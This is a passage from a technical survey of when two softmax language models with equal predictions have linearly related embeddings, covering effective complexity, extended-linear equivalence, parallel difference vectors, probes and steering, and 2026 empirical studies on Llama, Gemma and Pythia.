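The theorem covers equal probabilities across the tokens in every possible set. Text uses a tiny fraction of those sets, which lowers the requirement, but its unequal probabilities can raise it. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) points out that the bottleneck limits the probabilities a model can assign but not which token it can rank first. Identifiability depends on all the probabilities, including those of unlikely tokens.

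Measurements are consistent with the theory that models do worst in contexts with many plausible continuations. Zucchet and colleagues trained small transformers on text generated from known three-word statistics, and found that widening the embedding helped in these contexts and made almost no difference where only one continuation was possible. Izzo found that Pythia models have trouble with frequent contexts that have many possible continuations. Limited width is only one possible cause of this difficulty, since Zucchet and colleagues also show that distributions over many continuations take longer to learn and give noisier gradients.

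### When the best approximation is not unique

If d is too small, both models can at best reach the closest distribution they can express. The theorem would still apply if they reached the same one, because it requires only that the two models agree with each other. Nelson and colleagues illustrate this with linear regression. No straight line fits curved data, but there is normally only one least-squares line, so everyone who fits a line gets the same one. Softmax models don't always have a single best fit, because they learn the embeddings and the unembeddings together.

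Suppose a language has three words, A, B and C, and three equally common contexts. Each context favours a different word, which follows with probability 0.5, while the other two have probability 0.25 each. A model with d = 2 can match these distributions exactly. A model with d = 1 has to place the words along a line, and its loss is lowest when one word is halfway between the other two, for example with unembeddings 0 for A, 1 for B and −1 for C. The best embeddings are then 0 for the context that favours A, 0.38 for the one that favours B and −0.38 for the one that favours C. The three words are interchangeable in the data, so models with B or C in the middle have the same loss. The table gives the probability each model assigns to the favoured word.

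| Favoured word | Data | Model with A in the middle | Model with B in the middle | Model with C in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

All three models are global optima and meet the diversity condition, but their distributions and embeddings differ. In one dimension, a linear map is multiplication by a single number, so it can't turn the 0 that the first model assigns to context A into the third model's 0.38.

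Low-rank matrix approximation has a similar problem. The best rank-r approximation of a matrix, measured by squared error, keeps the r largest singular values and drops the rest. If the last one kept equals the first one dropped, several approximations can be equally good. For example, the 2 × 2 identity matrix has two singular values equal to 1, and the matrices with diagonals (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both best rank-1 approximations of it. Language models minimise cross-entropy, not squared error, but the analogy suggests that exact ties should be rare, because a slight change in the data would normally break them. In the three-word language, the tie would break if one context were a little less common than the other two. The best model would then put that context's favoured word in the middle, because the middle word's context is fitted worst. Near-ties are more plausible, and they would let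 two training runs reach almost the same loss with noticeably different distributions.

Any theorem about trained models that cannot match their data therefore has to assume that the best-fitting distribution is unique, and Nelson and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. They fix the unembeddings and consider, for each input, the softmax distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the data distribution. They assume that this closest distribution exists, that it is unique for almost every input, and that the network can produce the embedding that gives it. The data distribution need not have the softmax form. From these assumptions they conclude that all optima share one distribution, which gives linear identifiability.

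The assumption as written is too weak for that conclusion, since it applies to one set of unembeddings at a time. The three-word language satisfies it because the best embeddings are unique for each of the three arrangements of the words. The proof requires the best distribution to be unique over all embeddings and unembeddings together, which is much harder to verify for a real dataset.

Izzo compared versions of Pythia that differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data, which gives some evidence on whether real models approach a common distribution. At 70 million parameters, two runs differed more from each other, on average, than from the corpus counts. At the two larger sizes, the runs were closer to each other than to the counts. We would expect this if larger models were approaching a shared best approximation that is not the data's distribution.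 However, the runs still differed moderately on many contexts.

### Continuations that never occur

A softmax never assigns probability zero. Suppose a context always has the same continuation, and the model's logit for that continuation exceeds the logit for the only alternative by z. The loss is log(1 + e^(−z)), which is about 0.00005 at z = 10 and keeps falling as z grows without ever reaching zero, so a model flexible enough to fit this context has no optimum.

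Yang and colleagues avoid the difficulty by assuming that every token has some chance of following every context, to allow for errors and the flexibility of language. Nelson and colleagues make the same assumption and consider it trivially satisfied for GPT-type models if any token might come next. The assumption is reasonable for language, because people make typing errors, but it is false for any finite corpus, including the one used to compute the training loss. Izzo estimates that only about 1% of the contexts in Pythia's training data are short enough to be likely to recur. Nearly all the others occur once, so they have only one recorded continuation.

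Training stops after a finite number of steps, so real models are at best close to such a limit. Two models can approach the same limit without being linearly related. The parabola construction works for any distinct values of t, so one model could give four tokens the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 while another gives them 0, 1, 2 and 4. Both approach certainty about the right token in every context. With the first token as pivot, the only linear map that matches the second and third tokens across the two models is the identity, which does not match the fourth.

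## What survives when models differ in width or leave dimensions unused

*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) examines seven Pythia models with embedding widths from 512 to 4,096. The theorem in the previous sections can apply to only one pair of them, the models with 1 billion and 1.4 billion weights, because no other two have the same width. It also doesn't apply to the 10-class image classifier with 512 dimensions, which can't meet the diversity condition. Marconato and colleagues proved a more general theorem that requires neither equal widths nor diversity. It compares only the parts of the two representations that affect the logits.

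### The parts that affect the logits

Let U be the span of a model's embeddings f(x), meaning the set of all their weighted sums, and let V be the span of its shifted unembeddings. The diversity condition requires both U and V to be the whole d-dimensional space. Without it, either may be smaller.

As with the 10-class classifier, any component of f(x) perpendicular to V does not affect the probabilities. Marconato and colleagues give an example with two dimensions and three tokens, with unembeddings (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). These vectors span the plane, but with the first token as pivot the shifted unembeddings are (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), so V is only the vertical axis. The first coordinate of an embedding therefore doesn't affect the probabilities, and a second model can add 0.2 times a cosine of that coordinate to it. This bends the embeddings into a wave, which no linear map can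 undo.

To remove such components in general, split each embedding into a part that lies in U and is perpendicular to V, and a remainder that is perpendicular to the first part. The remainders span a subspace M, which is also what we get by projecting V onto U. In the same way, projecting U onto V gives a subspace N for the unembeddings. Write P_M and P_N for the orthogonal projections onto M and N, which send each vector to the nearest point of the subspace. Then

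f(x)·g₀(y) = P_M f(x) · P_N g₀(y) for every x and y. (2)

Using the intersection of U and V instead can discard too much. Suppose all embeddings have the form (s, 0) and all shifted unembeddings the form (t, t). The lines U and V meet only at zero, but the inner product of an embedding and a shifted unembedding is st. Here M is the horizontal axis and N is the diagonal, so equation (2) keeps everything.

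M and N both equal the intersection of U and V when projecting onto U and V gives the same result in either order. In Marconato and colleagues' three-dimensional example, U contains the first and second axes and V the first and third. An embedding (a, b, 0) and a shifted unembedding (c, 0, e) have the product ac, so only the first axis affects it, and M and N both equal that axis. The paper reaches this conclusion but misprints the projection onto V as the projection onto the second and third axes, which would make M and N the second axis.

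### Effective complexity

M and N always have the same dimension, which Marconato and colleagues call the effective complexity of the model. It equals the dimension of U minus the dimension of the subspace of U perpendicular to V, and it is at most d.

Effective complexity is also the rank of the matrix R from the previous section, computed from the model's log ratios instead of the data's. Two models with the same probabilities therefore have the same effective complexity, even if their widths differ.

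*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) defines logit rank, a stricter quantity than effective complexity that also depends only on a model's outputs. It uses matrices with a row for each history and a column for each possible future, which may be several tokens long. A model has logit rank d if every such matrix has rank at most d. This holds exactly when a simple recurrent model can produce the same distribution using d hidden numbers, which it updates at each step with a matrix chosen by the latest token. Effective complexity concerns only the next token, so a low value does not imply a low logit rank.

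### The theorem

Take two models with widths d and d′, and mark everything that belongs to the second with a prime. They are extended-linearly equivalent if they have the same effective complexity k and there are two d × d′ matrices A and B of rank k such that, for every x and y,

P_M f(x) = A P_M′ f′(x), P_N g₀(y) = B P_N′ g₀′(y), and AᵀB = P_M′ P_N′.

A must map M′ onto M and B must map N′ onto N, both invertibly. (The paper defines A and B as "full-rank", but its proof establishes rank k, which can be smaller than both widths.) The third equation relates B to A, as B = A⁻ᵀ did before.

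The theorem states that two models over the same outputs, whatever their widths, assign equal probabilities for every input if and only if they are extended-linearly equivalent.

One direction follows by substitution. If the three equations hold, then

P_M f(x) · P_N g₀(y) = f′(x)ᵀ P_M′ AᵀB P_N′ g₀′(y) = P_M′ f′(x) · P_N′ g₀′(y),

because projecting twice has the same effect as projecting once. By equation (2), the two models have the same log ratios, and therefore the same probabilities.

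The other direction begins, as before, by subtracting the pivot, which gives f(x)·g₀(y) = f′(x)·g₀′(y). Choose enough outputs for their shifted unembeddings to span V in the first model and V′ in the second, and make these vectors the columns of L and L′. Then Lᵀ f(x) = L′ᵀ f′(x). The earlier proof multiplied by the inverse of Lᵀ, but L may now have no inverse. Marconato and colleagues use the pseudo-inverse, which undoes a matrix where this is possible and gives zero elsewhere. It recovers the projection of f(x) onto V:

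P_V f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁺ L′ᵀ f′(x).

This projection determines P_M f(x). M contains no nonzero vector perpendicular to V, so two different vectors in M cannot have the same projection onto V. A linear map therefore turns P_V f(x) into P_M f(x). On the right-hand side, L′ᵀ f′(x) depends only on P_M′ f′(x), so P_M f(x) is a linear function of P_M′ f′(x). Exchanging the two models gives a linear map in the opposite direction, so M and M′ have the same dimension and A is invertible between them. Repeating the argument with a set of inputs in place of the outputs gives B.

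The earlier theorem is a special case. If the first model meets the diversity condition, M and N are the whole d-dimensional space and k = d. If the second model also has width d, M′ and N′ must be the whole space too. The projections are then identity maps, so the third equation becomes AᵀB = I, which gives B = A⁻ᵀ.

### A wide model and a narrow model with the same predictions

Let each input x be a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂). A wide model has the embedding (x₁, x₂, h(x)), where h can be any nonlinear function, and the unembeddings (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) for its three outputs. The third coordinate of every unembedding is zero, so h(x) doesn't affect the logits. A narrow model has the embedding (x₁/2, x₂ − x₁/2) and the unembeddings (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1). Both models have the logits 0, x₁ and x₂. The table uses h(x) = x₁x₂.

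| Input | Wide embedding | Narrow embedding | Probabilities, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.16, 0.42, 0.42 |
| (1, −1) | (1, −1, −1) | (0.5, −1.5) | 0.24, 0.67, 0.09 |
| (−1, 1) | (−1, 1, −1) | (−0.5, 1.5) | 0.24, 0.09, 0.67 |
| (−1, −1) | (−1, −1, 1) | (−0.5, −0.5) | 0.58, 0.21, 0.21 |

A linear regression from the narrow embedding to the wide one fits the first two coordinates exactly. The third is uncorrelated with both narrow coordinates, so its best linear prediction is zero for every input, and the regression explains two thirds of the total variance. If the wide model used h(x) = 10x₁x₂ instead, the regression would explain about 2% of the variance, even though the model's probabilities would be the same.

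The wide embeddings span all three dimensions, so U is the whole space, while V is the plane of the first two coordinates. M and N are therefore both this plane, and the effective complexity is 2. After projection onto M, the wide embedding is (x₁, x₂, 0), and the relation

(x₁, x₂, 0) = A f′(x), where A has the rows (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 0),

is exact for every input and every choice of h. The matrix B has the rows (0.5, −0.5), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and AᵀB is the 2 × 2 identity matrix, as the theorem requires.

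Regression from the wide embedding to the narrow one is exact even without projection, because it can give h(x) a weight of zero. If both models had unused dimensions with unrelated contents, regression without projection would not be exact in either direction.

### How much of their width real models use

The theorem applies to image classifiers with few classes even when their widths differ. For example, two 10-class networks with 512 and 2,048 dimensions both have an effective complexity of at most 9, so if they give the same probabilities, the relevant parts of their embeddings must agree up to an invertible linear map.

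Language models leave far fewer dimensions unused. Each singular value of the unembedding matrix measures how strongly the logits respond when the embedding moves along one of a set of perpendicular directions. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that GPT-2 Small's singular values fall sharply to near zero at about the 755th of 768, which leaves about a dozen directions that hardly affect the logits. Xu found two near-zero singular values in Qwen3-8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, and three in Qwen3-1.7B, which has 2,048. The seven Pythia models and Llama-3.1-8B had none, but the Pythia models still lose one direction because their final normalisation step subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates before the unembedding.

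These measurements cover only the unembeddings, but if the embeddings also vary in nearly every direction, each model's effective complexity is close to its width. Two such models with different widths then have different effective complexities, so by the theorem they can't have the same distribution. The smallest Pythia model has an effective complexity of at most 512, and the largest one Xu examined probably has an effective complexity of about 4,000. For most pairs of language models with different widths, the theorem therefore implies that their distributions differ, but it gives no guarantee of how similar their representations are. In 2026, Nielsen and colleagues derived guarantees for models whose distributions are close, but they assume that both models have the same width.

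We can't get around this by treating the directions with the smallest singular values as unused. In ten language models, Xu took the final vector's component in the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values and replaced it with its average over other documents. This moved the logits less than random changes of the same length did, but the KL divergence between the old and new predictions and the rise in the loss were on average several times as large. According to Xu, this is because a few plausible next tokens, such as "cup" and "glass" after "She poured the milk into the", can differ mainly along directions in which the vocabulary as a whole varies little. A cut-off that ignores small singular values could therefore remove some of the most important parts of M.

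Even directions that have almost no effect on the logits can be useful to the network. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons in GPT-2 Small's last layer that write almost exclusively to the dozen directions with near-zero singular values. These neurons affect the output through the final normalisation, which divides the vector by a measure of its size. A larger component in those directions shrinks all the others, so the logits move closer together and the model becomes less confident. This is consistent with the theorem, because the embedding f(x) is the vector after normalisation. But comparing the relevant parts of two models requires normalising before projecting, since removing the component before normalisation would change the probabilities.

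Such directions may also matter in earlier layers. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) describes Cancedda's 2024 finding that the hidden state of the start-of-text token lies almost entirely in the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values. Other tokens can direct spare attention to that token without distorting the logits.

### Models with different vocabularies

The theorem still requires the two models to choose among the same outputs, which excludes most comparisons between language models from different developers. For example, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B both have 4,096 dimensions, but Llama has 128,256 unembeddings and Qwen has 151,936.

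Marconato and colleagues conjecture that extended linear equivalence holds on the shared tokens under suitable conditions on the next-token probabilities. One sufficient condition is that, for every text, the two models agree on the shared tokens' probabilities after these are rescaled to add up to 1. Each model restricted to the shared tokens in this way is still a softmax model with the same embeddings, so the theorem applies, with M and N computed from the shared tokens alone.

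Agreement of this kind is hard to expect, even from models that assign the same probability to every text. Suppose that after "She was" the next word is "sad" with probability 0.20, "unhappy" with probability 0.10 and "unkind" with probability 0.05, and that no other likely word begins with "un". One vocabulary has a token for "unhappy" but splits "unkind" into "un" and "kind". The other splits both words after "un". The first model gives "un" a probability of 0.05 and the second gives it 0.15, while both give "sad" 0.20. The ratio of "un" to "sad" is 0.25 in the first model and 0.75 in the second, so the models disagree on the log ratio of two tokens they share. A proof of the conjecture would need to assume a condition that excludes such cases, or compare the probabilities of whole words or longer strings.

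## Linear properties that every equivalent model shares

Researchers often describe a model's representations geometrically, reporting that two difference vectors are parallel, that a plane separates true sentences from false ones, or that two concepts are at right angles. If two models of equal width give the same probabilities and meet the diversity condition, their embeddings satisfy f(x) = A f′(x) for some invertible matrix A. A geometric claim about one model is therefore guaranteed to hold for the other only if every invertible linear map preserves it.

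### Sorting the properties

In the earlier example with two dimensions and three outputs, the unembeddings were (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the first model and (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1) in the second. If we add a fourth output with the unembedding (1, 1) in the first model and (3, 1) in the second, the two models still assign equal probabilities for every input. The four unembeddings form a square in the first model and a slanted parallelogram in the second.

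| Property | First model | Second model | Do all invertible linear maps preserve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle between the vectors of outputs 2 and 3 | 90 degrees | 45 degrees | No |
| Distance between outputs 1 and 2 | 1 | 2 | No |
| Whether output 1 or output 3 is nearer to output 2 | Output 1 | Output 3 | No |
| Line from 1 to 2 is parallel to line from 3 to 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of dimensions the vectors span | 2 | 2 | Yes |

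Linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors, also carry over, as the first section showed, but individual coordinates do not. In this example, the second coordinate of the first model's embedding is the sum of the second model's two coordinates. If each of those two coordinates tracked one concept, their sum would track a mixture of both.

Some nonlinear shapes are partly preserved. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) lists studies that found the days of the week arranged in a circle inside language models. An invertible linear map can stretch a circle into an ellipse, but it can't cut the loop open or straighten it. At the last layer, equivalent models would therefore share the loop but not necessarily the even spacing of the days.

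Equivalent models are only guaranteed to agree on word analogies that hold exactly. The usual test computes "king" − "man" + "woman" and picks the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result. If the four words' vectors form an exact parallelogram, the result is the vector for "queen" in every equivalent model. If the parallelogram is only approximate, the choice depends on angles, which can differ between equivalent models, so their test scores can differ too.

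### Parallel differences and proportional odds

A well-known example of a linear property is that the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues show what this means for a model's predictions. For any text s,

log [p(easy | s) / p(easiest | s)] = f(s)·(g(easy) − g(easiest)),

as in the derivation of equation (1). If the first difference vector is β times the second, then

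log [p(easy | s) / p(easiest | s)] = β log [p(lucky | s) / p(luckiest | s)] for every text s.

For example, if β = 2 and "lucky" is three times as likely as "luckiest" after some text, then "easy" is nine times as likely as "easiest" after the same text. The converse also holds. If the log-odds are proportional with ratio β for every text, then g(easy) − g(easiest) − β(g(lucky) − g(luckiest)) is perpendicular to every text's embedding. Under the diversity condition this vector is zero, so the differences are parallel.

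Parallelism is therefore a property of the model's probabilities, so every equivalent model must share it. But we should expect real models to have only approximately parallel differences. After "Take it", the word "easy" is far more likely than "easiest" because "take it easy" is a set phrase. Exact parallelism would require "lucky" to be more likely than "luckiest" by a corresponding margin there too, although neither word makes sense.

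The result does not depend on what the text means. Marconato and colleagues point out that the differences between the representations of two pairs of random strings could also be parallel if the model's probabilities had the right symmetry. They attribute the parallel differences that reflect meaning to regularities in the text people write.

### Relations, probes and steering

Marconato and colleagues build their other definitions on relational linearity, an idea that Paccanaro and Hinton introduced in 2001. Take a text s, such as "All roads lead to Rome", and a question q, such as "What is the written language?". Write sq for the text followed by the question. The model linearly represents q if a matrix T and a vector t satisfy

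f(sq) = T f(s) + t for every text s.

The same map takes the embedding of any text to the embedding of that text followed by the question. The full definition requires this only on a subspace Γ of the span of the shifted unembeddings. Researchers choose Γ to contain the differences between the unembeddings of the answers they care about, such as "English" and "Italian", and project both the map's output and the embedding with the question onto Γ before comparing them.

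Linear probing is a consequence. Let γ = g(yes) − g(no) be the difference for a yes-or-no question, and suppose that γ lies in Γ. The log-odds of "yes" after the question are

f(sq)·γ = f(s)·(Tᵀγ) + t·γ,

which is a linear probe on f(s) with weights Tᵀγ and bias t·γ. This is stricter than the usual idea of a probe. It must reproduce the model's own probabilities exactly, including its mistakes, and it must do so for every string. A text like "Answer no to whatever I ask next" would have to fit the same linear formula as ordinary sentences, so exact relational linearity is unlikely in a model that follows instructions.

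The proof of the identifiability theorem showed that, under the diversity condition, f(s) is a fixed matrix times r(s), the list of d log ratios between the probabilities of possible next tokens after s. We can therefore state relational linearity without mentioning representations. It means that the log-odds of two answers, once the question is appended to the text, are a weighted sum of the log ratios for the text alone, plus a constant. The language of a text is a favourable case because French text raises the probability of "le" relative to "the", so the next-token probabilities already contain the answer to "Is the text written in English?". Whether a text contains a plus sign affects the next word much less.

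The third property is steering, which means adding a vector v to f(s) to change the answer to one question without changing the answers to others. Marconato and colleagues give the example of changing the answer to "Is the previous sentence written in English?" without changing whether it is judged to be in Italian or to contain a plus sign. The probe for each yes-or-no question j measures the embedding along the direction u_j = T_jᵀγ. To change only the answer to question 0, v must satisfy v·u₀ ≠ 0 and v·u_j = 0 for every other question j. Such a vector exists exactly when u₀ is not a weighted sum of the other directions.

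The paper's condition is weaker because it considers the other questions' directions one at a time instead of their combined span. If u₀ = u₁ + u₂, the condition holds, but any v perpendicular to u₁ and u₂ is also perpendicular to u₀, so no steering vector exists.

This definition also describes what the linear formula predicts, not the effect of intervening on a transformer. A transformer uses the last-layer vector f(s) only to score the next token, so adding v to it changes that token's probabilities but can't directly change the answer to a question later in the text. Steering experiments usually change earlier layers, whose activations feed into later positions.

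### The all-or-none theorem

Suppose that one model linearly represents q on Γ, and that a second model with the same width and probabilities satisfies f = A f′ with A invertible. When Γ is the whole space, substitution gives A f′(sq) = T A f′(s) + t, and so

f′(sq) = (A⁻¹TA) f′(s) + A⁻¹t.

The second model also linearly represents q, with the matrix A⁻¹TA in place of T. The two matrices have the same rank and eigenvalues, but their individual entries can differ. When Γ is smaller, the same calculation works for the inner products with vectors in Γ, and the second model's subspace consists of the vectors Aᵀγ for γ in Γ.

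Marconato and colleagues prove the general version for models that are only extended-linearly equivalent, so that widths may differ and some dimensions may be unused. Recall that M and N are the subspaces of the embeddings and unembeddings that affect the logits. The theorem has two conditions:

- Γ lies inside N.
- The directions Tᵀγ, for γ in Γ, lie inside M.

If both conditions hold, every model with the same probabilities linearly represents q on a corresponding subspace. The property therefore holds in all equivalent models or in none, and it implies linear probing wherever it holds. When the diversity condition holds, M and N are the whole space, so both conditions are met automatically.

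The second condition excludes cases like the following. Suppose a model's embedding has a third coordinate that never affects the logits and equals 1 for English texts and −1 for all others. When the question "Is the text written in English?" follows a text, the network moves this value into a coordinate that does affect the logits and answers correctly. A linear probe can read the answer from f(s), before the question is added. Now take a second model with the same logits for every input but with 0 in the third coordinate. It can still answer the question, because it processes the text again when it computes f(sq). But if the first two coordinates contain no information about the language, no probe can recover the answer from its f(s). Here Tᵀγ points along the unused coordinate, which lies outside M.

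Similarly, the theorem guarantees only that vectors parallel inside N in one model correspond to vectors parallel inside N′ in the other. Suppose that the third coordinate of every embedding is zero, and that the differences for "easy"/"easiest" and "lucky"/"luckiest" are (1, 0, 5) and (1, 0, −3), which form an angle of about 150 degrees. After projection onto N, which excludes the third axis, both become (1, 0, 0). An equivalent model with zeros in place of 5 and −3 would have exactly parallel differences.

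### Why plots show more than the theorem guarantees

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, and researchers often plot vectors along the first two of these directions. Marconato and colleagues point out that such plots should often fail to show parallelism. The theorem doesn't limit the size of components outside M and N, and if these were large, they would dominate the variance and the plot would mostly show them. Yet published plots show clear parallel lines, for instance between countries and their capitals.

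They suggest two explanations. The first is that the chosen width happens to satisfy the diversity condition, so no components lie outside M and N. The singular values of GPT-2's and Pythia's unembeddings, described in the previous section, make this plausible for language models. But it can't be the full explanation, because PCA depends on the choice of A. Parallel vectors stay parallel in any linear projection, but if A stretched an unrelated direction a thousandfold, that direction would dominate the first component and the interesting differences would shrink to almost nothing in the plot. The plot is readable only if A doesn't do this.

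The second explanation is that architecture or training favours some of the equivalent models, a possibility raised in the first section. We can identify part of the mechanism for unembeddings. The gradient of the loss with respect to an unembedding is a weighted sum of embeddings, so plain gradient descent never changes the component perpendicular to all embeddings. That component keeps its small random starting value unless weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, makes it smaller. Most language models are trained with optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each coordinate separately, so the argument is only approximate for them. It doesn't apply to embeddings, because a whole network computes them.

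One of the two plots that Marconato and colleagues cite shows word2vec vectors, which the identifiability theorem doesn't cover. The puzzle is therefore best posed for last-layer vectors of softmax models.

### Why linear properties arise at all

The all-or-none theorem would still be true if no language model had any linear properties. Marconato and colleagues say they explain why many models would share such properties, and leave open why any model has them. For parallelism, the log-odds result turns the question of why any model has it into a question about text. If people's choices between "easy" and "easiest" and between "lucky" and "luckiest" had proportional log-odds in every context, any diverse model that matched the text would have parallel differences for the two pairs.

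Jiang and colleagues (2024) proposed an explanation for how linear properties arise. They assumed that hidden variables, such as the topic or the language, generate text, and argued that training with softmax and cross-entropy then promotes linear structure in the last layer. This is compatible with the account of Marconato and colleagues, since a linear property that arose this way in one model would hold in every equivalent model. Unlike Marconato and colleagues, however, Jiang and colleagues rely on assumptions about how text is generated.

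Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) addressed the problem that angles between concepts depend on the matrix A. Lee and colleagues describe the three notions of a linear concept in that work: pairs of words that differ only in the concept, such as "king" and "queen", have differences in a shared subspace; a linear probe can measure the concept; or adding a vector can change it. Park and colleagues showed that a suitably chosen inner product, the causal inner product, unifies the three.

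Their estimate of this inner product uses the covariance matrix Σ of the unembeddings. In place of the ordinary product u·v of two unembedding differences, it takes u·Σ⁻¹v. If we multiply every unembedding by A⁻ᵀ, then Σ becomes A⁻ᵀΣA⁻¹, and the matrices cancel:

(A⁻ᵀu)ᵀ (A⁻ᵀΣA⁻¹)⁻¹ (A⁻ᵀv) = uᵀ A⁻¹ A Σ⁻¹ Aᵀ A⁻ᵀ v = uᵀ Σ⁻¹ v.

For the four outputs in the table above, the angle between the vectors of outputs 2 and 3 under this product is 90 degrees in both models, although the ordinary angle is 90 degrees in one model and 45 degrees in the other.

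Equivalent models now agree on the angle, but the angle still depends on which outputs we include. If we leave out the fourth output, the product gives 60 degrees in both models. It gives 60 degrees for any three outputs in two dimensions that don't lie on a line, so in that case the angle contains no information about the model. Weighting common tokens more heavily in Σ would give a different inner product, and equivalent models would agree on its angles too.

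Park and colleagues reported that concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and the choice between English and French, are orthogonal under their inner product in LLaMA-2 7B. Later work weakened this evidence. According to Lee and colleagues, Golechha and Nandi (2024) observed that even random concepts are nearly orthogonal in high-dimensional spaces, and a follow-up found that whitening, which is what using Σ⁻¹ amounts to, can make random vectors nearly orthogonal.

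### Measurements of relational linearity in 2026

The study closest to Marconato and colleagues' definitions is *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, by Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026). They tested Llama-3.1-8B (4,096-dimensional vectors) and Gemma-2-2B (2,304-dimensional vectors). Each model answered one question about each of 8,000 to 10,000 sentences: which of 20 languages it is in, whether its tense is past, present or future, whether it states a fact or an opinion, or whether it is true. They then trained a linear probe on the model's vector for the sentence alone to predict the model's distribution over the allowed answers, using the KL divergence from that distribution as the loss.

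The table gives the results for Llama at the middle layer, on sentences held out from training. Agreement is an F1 score, which is 1 when the probe's top answer always matches the model's. In the control, the researchers shuffled the vectors so that each sentence got another sentence's vector.

| Question | Agreement with Llama's top answer | KL divergence, probe | KL divergence, shuffled control |
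|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.98 | 0.06 | 2.04 |
| Tense | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.57 |
| Fact or opinion | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| True or false | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.49 |

Llama was poor at telling facts from opinions. Its answers scored 0.63 against the correct labels, slightly below the 0.64 from always choosing the more common label, yet the probe predicted the model's answers fairly well. The probe tracks those answers rather than the correct labels, as the definition requires.

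The results for Gemma were weaker. The probe agreed well on tense and truth, with an F1 score of at least 0.90, but its F1 score on language was only 0.62, with a KL divergence of 2.19. Gemma's answers about facts and opinions barely varied with the sentence. A model that always gives the same answer satisfies the definition trivially, with T = 0, so Valer and colleagues devised a score from 0 to 1 that detects such cases. Gemma scored 0.91 on the question about facts and opinions.

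They also reworded the questions, replacing "True" and "False" with "Valid" and "Invalid" or with "Yes" and "No". Agreement was still 0.93 or 0.94 for Llama's middle layer and between 0.90 and 0.92 for Gemma's. Agreement varied more in Gemma's early layers. Marconato and colleagues had proved that if the answers to two questions have proportional log-odds for every text, and the embeddings vary enough on the relevant subspaces, then the embeddings after those questions are linearly related on those subspaces. The experiment is consistent with this result, although it compares probes rather than embeddings.

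In both models the KL divergence often rose again in the last layers, where the theorem applies. The log-ratio version of the definition suggests that this happens because the last-layer vector for a sentence depends only on the next-token probabilities, which may contain little information about whether the sentence is true.

By the all-or-none theorem, if one model has a linear property, every equivalent model has it too. This study can't test the theorem because Llama and Gemma have different widths, vocabularies and probabilities, so they aren't equivalent. The finding that language is almost perfectly linear in one and much less so in the other therefore doesn't contradict it. The study does test whether each model has the property, but it departs from the definition by measuring approximate agreement on selected sentences, mostly using middle layers, and putting the question before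 the sentence instead of after it.

Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026), in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, studied 40 relations between words, such as singular and plural or country and language, using vectors from GloVe (an older method for learning word vectors) and the language models RoBERTa and ModernBERT. They call a relation linear if two matrices map the vectors of two words to the same point exactly when the words are related. The error was 0 for all grammatical relations in all three models. It averaged about 0.46 for relations involving world knowledge and 0.81 to 0.92 for relations of meaning such as part and whole.

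Simple algebra can account for much of this pattern. The method joins the two vectors of a pair into one, which has 600 dimensions for GloVe. Word-formation relations, such as that between a verb and the noun derived from it, have only about 125 related pairs on average. With so many more dimensions than related pairs, a matrix can send all the related pairs to zero and keep the unrelated pairs away from zero for almost any vectors, including random ones. Nedumpozhimana and colleagues measured the error on the same pairs they used for fitting, so a zero error is weak evidence about the models.

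Some error is unavoidable for relations in which a word can have many partners. For example, India is related to both Hindi and English, while Britain is related to English but not Hindi. The joined vector for Britain and Hindi equals the vector for Britain and English, plus the one for India and Hindi, minus the one for India and English. A matrix that sends the three related pairs to zero must therefore also send Britain and Hindi to zero, so no choice of word vectors makes the relation exactly linear.

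The third study tests a property that invertible linear maps don't preserve. In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model arranges words for states of water, such as "icy water" and "boiling water", in the same way as the matching temperatures. They computed a steering vector for each concept in Gemma-2-2B, which is the average difference between the model's internal vectors on texts with and without the concept. Within each domain, they subtracted the steering vectors in pairs and computed the cosine distances between the resulting differences. They then compared the rank order of these distances across the two domains.

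At layer 10 the rank correlation was 0.62, compared with an average of about 0.3 when the researchers randomly reassigned the labels. Corresponding differences in the two domains were nearly perpendicular, with a mean cosine of 0.07, so the domains shared an arrangement but not a direction for "warmer". Three metaphors, including argument as war, gave similar results, though one lost significance at layer 10 when the researchers removed one weak pair. Only 2 of 10 pairs of professions scored above chance.

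The results for temperature and the metaphors held up in OLMo-3.1-32B and Qwen3-32B. Identifiability does not predict this agreement between models, even at the last layer, because an invertible linear map can reorder cosine distances. Like the readable PCA plots, the agreement suggests that something else, in the training data or the training process, leads different models to similar angles. Cowley and colleagues propose that such an arrangement lets a model compare distant domains through a simple map, but they did not test whether the models use it.

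## How linear agreement between models is measured

By the theorem, f(x) = A f′(x) for models with equal probabilities. Trained models have only roughly equal probabilities, so researchers need a score for how close two sets of vectors are to being linearly related. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys more than thirty scores and classifies them by which transformations of the vectors leave the score unchanged.

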